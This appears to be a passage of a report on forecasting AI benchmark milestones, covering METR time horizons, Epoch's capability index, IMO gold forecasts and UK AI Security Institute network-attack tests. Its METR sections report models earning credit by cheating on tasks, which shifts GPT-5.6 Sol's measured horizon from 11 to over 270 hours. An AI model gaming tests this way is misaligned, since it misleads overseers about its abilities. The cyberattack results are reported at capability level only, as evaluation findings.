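For a score a few months ahead, a logistic curve with a plausible ceiling is a good starting point. If nobody has audited the test, the forecaster should try several ceilings. Knowing how many problems models have solved at least once also helps, because later models are likely to solve those reliably. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the Tiers 1–3 problems at least once, while the best single run had solved 29%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% a few months later. Later models can also exceed the share solved at least once. On Tier 4 that share was 42% when GPT-5.4 Pro held the record, and Google's system soon solved 48% in Google's own test.

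The date of saturation is harder to predict because the curve is nearly flat at the top. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% passes 90% in January 2027 but doesn't pass 97.6%, three problems more, until June. The last few problems may be exceptionally hard or broken, and the trend on the other problems gives little information about either possibility. If the forecasting question requires every problem to be solved, one broken problem is enough to delay a positive resolution indefinitely.

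The next benchmark has no scores to extrapolate, but the lifetimes of earlier ones give a rough base rate. Tier 4 lasted 14 months, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, lasted about two years. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* argues that new mathematics tests are increasingly unlikely to last more than a year. A forecaster can be fairly confident that the first scores will be low, as long as the designers finish the benchmark before models can solve most of its problems.

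### The case against alarm

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argued on a 2026 Epoch podcast that pessimism about saturation goes too far. He said that more capable models give benchmarks more to measure, so researchers are learning more in absolute terms even if they answer a smaller share of their questions. Anyone who can find a useful task that AI fails after half a day's effort could build a new benchmark from it. GPQA also shows that a careful benchmark can stay useful when the way models work changes. It was finished in 2023, before today's reasoning models, and in Burnham's view those models did not really saturate it until winter 2025.

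Burnham added that even a test that models pass on the day it is released is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of their ability with a number. His colleague Tom Adamczewski saw this happen with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Models could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. They could also rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, a job Adamczewski guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

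The podcast's host objected that building a test can take six months, and models may have caught up by then. Burnham suggested releasing a few hard tasks first and abandoning the project if models solve them. Adamczewski guessed that AI tools had doubled his speed, but admitted that people estimate such gains badly. He was less worried about cost, because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful.

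Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends that new tests give up at least one familiar feature, such as short tasks, easy grading or questions that human experts can answer. The argument is convincing for someone who wants to know what models can do now. It is less reassuring for a forecaster, who needs comparable scores over several years, because each of these changes makes the new scores harder to compare with the old ones. This is a reason to combine many tests into an index that can outlast any one of them.

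## Time horizons and capability indices: many tests combined into one trend

Researchers have two main ways to build a trend that outlasts a single benchmark. They can combine scores from many benchmarks into one index, or they can measure every task on a common scale, such as how long it takes a person. Both approaches have produced fairly steady trends, but milestone dates forecast from them still vary by many months, depending on which years of data the forecaster extrapolates from and how the testers score the models.

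### Averages and single tasks

The simplest way to summarize performance on many tasks is to average the scores. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2023), a study for Epoch AI, tested how well training compute predicts such averages. The data covered 11 model designs in 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen predicted loss from compute, then performance from loss, and backtested these forecasts on larger models.

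Over a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for whole benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder BIG-Bench tasks. Single tasks were less predictable. The curves predicted more than half of them with an error under 10%, but had large errors on others, especially multiple-choice tasks. The forecasts also required models that had already made some progress.

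Even an average gives only a rough idea of when a milestone will arrive. Owen estimated that BIG-Bench scores would pass 80%, roughly human level, at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, with a 90% chance by 5 × 10²⁶, more than eight times as much compute.

### A general score from many benchmarks

In 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which start from published scores instead of training compute. They analyzed a table of models' benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, called PC-1, captured about 80% of the variation, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A forecaster can then fit a curve that predicts scores on a harder benchmark from PC-1, but must first test models from each new family on several benchmarks.

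*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Each method used either training compute or release date as its starting point. Some predicted the score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of capability, either PC-1 or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer.

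They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. The table shows the typical error in percentage points across six benchmarks, with large misses weighted more heavily.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
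|---|---|---|
| none | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A general measure helped most when the forecast was based on release date. Release date probably gave better forecasts than compute because later models benefit from better methods as well as more compute. But these errors cover only record-setting models, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

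Pimpale and colleagues then forecast agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, for January 2026. They based the forecast on Elo because it was available for almost every leading model. They predicted 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best one. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the second forecast was about 6 points too high. Their curve assumed a ceiling of 100% and did not account for the benchmark's faulty tests.

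The two forecasts are far apart because one harness was much better than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers roughly 200 models and 50 benchmarks, although most of the models have taken only a minority of the tests. It fills the gaps with a formula for the score of model m on benchmark b:

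score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped curve that Zhang and colleagues used for the best attainable scores. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when C_m equals D_b.

Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 50% on it, which gives X a capability of 0. Model Y scores 73%, for a capability of 1. Y also takes the harder benchmark and scores 27%, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. Model Z takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which gives it a capability of 3. X and Z are now on the same scale, although they never took the same test.

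In practice Epoch has to estimate the slopes too, so it adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. It then chooses a zero point and a unit, so a model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100. GPT-5, for example, had a value of 2.7 on an early version of the index and 150 after Epoch changed the scale.

Epoch estimates that the best model's index value has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Forecasters can extend this trend and convert the projected index value into a benchmark score using the benchmark's difficulty and slope. For example, if the best model is at 150 and scores 20% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 160, then at 14.5 points a year the best score should reach 50% in about 8 months and 80% in about 17. If no model has scored clearly above zero, as on ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026,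 any estimate of the benchmark's difficulty is little more than a guess.

The pace of the trend can also change. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. It found that on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the best models from all companies improved at twice the old pace, the first ten points in the example would take 4 months instead of 8.

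METR had reservations about this figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and that growth before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. The data also included unreleased models, so outsiders could not have seen the whole change. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders.

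### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's trend is based on task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

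METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then takes the geometric mean of their successful times. One very slow success affects this mean less than it would an ordinary average. When METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each model six times on every task and checks for attempts that earned credit by cheating.

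METR fits a separate curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is 320 minutes and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of 80-minute tasks, half of 320-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take about 21 hours. If β is 0.7 instead, the 50% horizon stays the same but the 80% horizon falls to 44 minutes. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time.

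The last step is to plot the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. If the points lie near a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and the slope gives its doubling time. In January, METR (2026) used an expanded set of 228 tasks to produce new estimates of the doubling time: 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

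The index gives a similar rate. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so at 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 122 to 130 days. The agreement is only limited confirmation, because both measures cover many of the same models and similar kinds of task.

### From a doubling time to a date

In METR's January estimates, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A forecaster might ask when a model will reach 40 hours, about one working week. That is 2,400 minutes, 7.5 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 2.9 times (log₂ 7.5 ≈ 2.9). Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the wait.

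| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Wait from November 2025 | 40-hour date | Forecast horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| since 2024 | 89 days | 258 days | August 2026 | 124 hours |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 380 days | December 2026 | 45 hours |
| since 2019 | 196 days | 571 days | June 2027 | 22 hours |

The choice of start date moves the milestone by ten months and changes the forecast for the end of 2026 more than fivefold. A longer series contains more models, but a shorter one is more relevant if the pace has changed. Without a good reason to prefer one, a forecaster should spread the probability over all three dates.

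The starting value matters almost as much. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At the 131-day rate, the upper value puts the 40-hour date in July 2026 and the lower one in April 2027. If a question asks about the 80% horizon instead, the date is much later. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it would reach 40 hours two doublings later, or almost nine months at the same rate.

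In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, set her median above the trend, at 24 hours, in case recent progress was faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

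METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the horizon would reach 40 hours in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, between the dates in the first two rows of the table. The long-run trend gave a date for the 40-hour horizon that was at least nine months too late.

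This is a good result for extrapolation, although the match is not exact. The reported figure is approximate, and an earlier model may have reached 40 hours first. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the new horizons are not strictly comparable with those from January.

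The recorded date also depends on METR's schedule. A test usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every important model. In 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether "reaches 40 hours by September" refers to the date the model is released or the date METR publishes the result.

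### Too few long tasks

To find the point where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. In February 2026, METR acknowledged that this expanded set was nearly saturated. It later marked any measurement above 16 hours on the set as unreliable, so it could not reliably measure the 40-hour milestone until it added longer tasks.

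The estimates had become very uncertain by Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a central estimate of 12 hours for that model, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. He points out that this range made it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's David Rein also described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

Cheating caused even greater uncertainty. In June 2026 METR gave three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored tasks on which the model had cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Counting more of these attempts on long tasks as successes moves the fitted curve towards longer times. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate. Sol had passed 40 hours before any of the dates in the table under two of the scoring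 rules, but was far below 40 hours under the third.

Mistakes in the analysis affect the forecast less. In March 2026 METR removed an unintended penalty from its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would delay the 40-hour forecast by about a third of a doubling, or six weeks at a doubling time of 131 days.

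### Objections to the units

A steady rise in index points or hours may not mean a steady rise in ability. The ECI's formula determines how much each gain in score counts. In the example with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%, but nobody has shown that these are equal improvements. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them, and a claim that progress has sped up depends on those distances.

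Designers also choose benchmarks in response to the models. Many tests released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strongest. If the tests increasingly favour the skills that developers are improving, the index can accelerate even though progress in other skills does not. Fitting a separate slope for each benchmark helps only if all the benchmarks follow curves of the same basic shape.

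Doubling a task's length does not always make it harder by the same amount, even though hours look like a more natural unit than index points. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

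This finding could explain part of the fast growth since 2024, because the leading models crossed much of the easy range around that time, but it probably does not explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Both horizons are above the easy range, and they imply a doubling time of about 113 days, though this figure relies on two uncertain estimates.

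Some critics doubt that the tasks and human times mean much. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. METR accepts much of the first point, since a computer scores every task, none involves working with other AI agents, and few penalize mistakes heavily. METR also thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project.

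### The case for the trends

METR argues in its defence that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also found similar growth in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly in length.

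An independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

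A forecast of what METR will report can be accurate even if METR's times are all too long by the same factor. The starting horizon and the later ones would contain the same error, so the forecast date for a reported 40 hours would not change. But the forecast also depends on METR keeping its method the same. When METR changed its task set in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, equal to almost three months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

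The objection about units is much stronger when someone treats a horizon of 40 hours as proof that AI can do a week of ordinary work. Naam compares the horizons with internal data from two AI companies, where models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. An estimate based on the ECI and METR's scale was 33 times the OpenAI figure. People who know a project well may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, which could explain much of the gap but would still leave a factor of about three.

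### One number and many abilities

A time horizon does not show which tasks of a given length a model can do. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a forecast of 50% would have been badly wrong for most of them.

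Success varies just as much with the type of work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. Newsroom America reports that models also had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful.

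Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI values, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A forecaster can use ECI to estimate the general pace of progress, but predicting when a model will meet that standard also requires repeated results on those tasks to estimate how far the models still have to go.

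## Two milestones: an Olympiad gold medal and a completed network-attack test

People had defined both milestones before any AI system reached them. One is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. The other is a complete run through "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that a British government institute built to test AI models. Both have partial scores, so forecasters could look for progress before the first success.

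### One point short of gold

IMO contestants attempt six problems over two days, in sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42 (Quach, 2024, *Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest*). About half of the contestants win medals, and roughly 8% win gold. The score needed for gold changes from year to year. In 2024 it was 29, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it.

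That year Google DeepMind tested two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems. According to its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the systems solved four problems perfectly and failed to solve the other two, both in combinatorics. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the IMO's rules.

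The systems were further from gold than one point suggests. People had translated the problems by hand into formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check proofs. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, 16 times the length of a contest session.

A system that submits only complete proofs scores in multiples of seven, so its next score after 28 is 35. Whether 28 is enough for gold depends on how the students score. The same four solutions would have reached gold-medal level in 2024 if the cut-off had been one point lower.

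### Two scores of 35 in 2025

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, from five complete solutions. Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it worked from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and kept to the time limit. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work and confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct. They did not check the model or how the company had run it.

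OpenAI arranged its own marking. In an announcement quoted by Willison, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that an experimental model had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and had to agree before a score became final. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* calls this an internal IMO-style test.

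In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematics professor calls both medals unofficial and describes the setting as a computerised approximation of the exam. That is fair, although Google DeepMind's score is hard to dispute because the coordinators marked its answers.

### The forecasts and their wording

The best-known forecasts come from a November 2021 exchange between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the final terms. Christiano put the chance that an AI "gets gold" at an Olympiad between 2022 and 2025 at 8%, provided that the AI was built before that contest and kept to the time limits. Yudkowsky put the chance of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025" at more than 16%.

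Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table also includes Metaculus, whose forecast came up in the 2021 exchange, and Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
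|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2021 | open-source AI wins gold by 2025 | about 8% |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | technical capability for gold by the end of 2025 | more than 16% |
| Christiano | February 2022 | gold at a contest from 2022 to 2025 | 8% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | mid-2022 | gold by 2025 | 2.3% |
| Experts in the tournament | mid-2022 | gold by 2025 | 8.6% |
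| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | gold by the end of 2025 | 45% |

Christiano first thought that gold by 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at past Olympiad papers and finding that four full solutions were enough for gold more often than he remembered. He had seen no new AI results that week, so the change reflected what he had learned about the contest.

He also forecast easier and harder targets, giving about a 20% chance of a bronze or silver medal and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined by number and subject to avoid later arguments. In 2024 AlphaProof solved a problem that only five contestants had solved, but this did not automatically settle the forecast, because the rule might have picked another problem and the solution might have taken too long.

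Christiano wrote that he and Yudkowsky had almost "no trend to extrapolate". Forecasters had more evidence by 2024. In April of that year, a reader of his post pointed out that an AI system had solved 27 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, compared with an average of 25.9 for gold medallists. In November 2021, the median Metaculus forecast for when an open-source AI would win gold was 2039. By October 2024, the median was July 2026, with a 50% chance of a date between March 2025 and October 2028.

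The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was at 69% when news of the 2024 result came out. Three days before the 2025 contest, traders thought gold slightly less likely than not. The price reached 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved yes with Christiano's agreement.

One surprising result is only weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano called this one bit of credit, since log₂(16/8) = 1. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. He added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so a reader could reasonably change their opinion by less.

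### What each rule would have changed

The two results of July 2025 meet some plausible requirements and fail others.

| Requirement | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| gold-level score within the contest's time limits | yes | yes |
| marking by the IMO's coordinators | yes | no |
| proofs in a formal language | no | no |
| model open to the public when the result came out | no | no |
| open-source model | no | no |

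Neither result would have counted for a forecasting question that required formal proofs. Google DeepMind's 2024 systems produced formal proofs, but they fell short of the required score and exceeded the time limit. Christiano accepted formal or informal proofs, and said in 2025 that he would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

Requiring open release makes a bigger difference. Yudkowsky had called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and left it out of his forecast. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* also left it out, though its other terms were close to those on Metaculus. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) kept the requirement, and its estimate after the July 2025 results was still 15 August 2026. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) once listed two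 related forecasts, 10 January 2026 for a publicly available language model and 21 June 2026, five months later, for an open-source AI.

The main question on that page is about the $5 million AIMO Prize, which has stricter rules. Winners must achieve a gold-level result in a competition that the prize's organisers approve, and they must share their model publicly. A company could therefore score 42 out of 42 at the IMO without winning the prize.

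The probability also depends on the deadline. Christiano meant a system built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of that year, and a much higher probability if they could attempt any past Olympiad paper at any time.

### Steps completed and full completions

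The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, built "The Last Ones", a 32-step network-attack test that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completion, by a model from Anthropic. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model.

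| Model | Report | Full completions in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | – |

The number of steps completed can rise while the number of full completions stays at zero. Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway on average, which was a warning that a later model might finish. Counting only full completions would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same as a model that failed at the first step.

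Still, the average was far from 32 when a model first completed the test. Ten attempts with an average of 22 steps make 220 steps, and the three full runs account for 96 of them. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the rise in the average came from the three full runs, so a forecaster who waited for the average to approach 32 would have missed the milestone.

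To estimate the chance of finishing from an average, a forecaster also has to know where models get stuck. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step. Multiplying that rate across all 32 steps gives a 22% chance of finishing; the same kind of multiplication makes exact-match scores rise late. A model with that chance would have a 91% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, but Opus 4.6 never did. This could be bad luck, but more likely some of the later steps are much harder than the early ones.

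Ten attempts also give only a rough success rate. With 3 completions in 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. The rise from 3 to 6 completions is not strong evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Better evidence comes from "Cooling Tower", the institute's other simulated network. The earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

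The institute cautions that neither network had active defenders, and that the tests did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. Completing a test in full therefore does not show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

### The computing budget

Results on "The Last Ones" improved with the number of tokens a model could use. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that even the best models had not levelled off. (It also reports that GPT-5.5 completed the test in 2 of 10 attempts, a figure from the institute's first report on the model.) With a higher limit, models might have succeeded more often, or a weaker model might have achieved the first completion earlier.

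First completions can't be compared fairly across these models because they had different numbers of attempts and different budgets. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten attempts at the full budget, while Claude Opus 4.5 and several others had only five. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ten attempts at a tenth of the budget, though these older models would probably have failed anyway.

The institute uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens for a separate set of shorter tasks, from which it estimates time horizons. Without this limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, and it always solved the sixth when the institute removed the limit.

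### Why the first success comes early

A milestone usually counts the first success by any laboratory, in any attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% |

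If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a typical attempt fails, but ten attempts will probably include a success. If three laboratories each make ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96%. Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its attempts, so the institute would have had a 70% chance of missing the milestone if it had run the test only once.

A model needs only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt to have an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On METR's time-horizon curve, with a slope of 1, it reaches that level 3.8 doublings of its time horizon before it succeeds half the time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the first success in ten attempts would come about a year and a half before models succeeded half the time.

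That calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of success because they think there is a 10% chance that the model has learned a skill the task needs, and that a model with the skill always succeeds. The chance of at least one success is then 10% whether the model makes one attempt or ten. Real cases usually fall between this example and full independence, because attempts by one model share its weaknesses but can take different paths. Models from different laboratories can also share weaknesses if they were trained on similar data with similar methods.

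A horizon measured on other tasks can also mislead. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which on the same curve implies a 38% chance of completing a 20-hour task. At that rate, ten independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but no attempt at "The Last Ones" succeeded.

Christiano's terms for the Olympiad limited how much one company could gain by trying repeatedly. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report only the best, although its system could write many proofs and choose one to submit. But if a hundred companies each made an attempt, a single gold would be enough, so having more companies compete still made success more likely.

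### How much warning there was

A year before the Olympiad gold, the best AI score was 28, one point below the cut-off. The main uncertainties were whether a system could solve one more problem and whether it could work fast enough. Google DeepMind's 2025 model did both with a different method, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The earlier score was useful for forecasting when a system would win gold but a poor guide to how that system would work.

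On "The Last Ones", the best earlier average was only half of the total steps. The institute's trend for shorter cyber tasks was rising quickly, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above it. The institute did not publish a forecast for the first completion, so there is no probability to score. A forecaster with the step counts would have had good reason to expect a completion eventually, but much less reason to predict it for April.

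The IMO takes place once a year, so a system that became good enough in September 2024 could not have shown it on a new exam until the following July. The institute, by contrast, can test a model whenever a company provides access, and it tested two versions of Mythos Preview within about two months. Both milestones also required someone to pay for the attempts and publish the results.

The institute's next major milestone came with much less warning. It spent five months building "Zero Energy", a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 per run. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2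 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so a forecasting question about the versions customers use could have a different answer.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the test "was solved the first time we used it". Forecasters therefore had no published series of partial scores to follow. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, but the result came out on 1 December 2026. If the institute had finished the test by early September, it might have recorded the milestone almost three months earlier.
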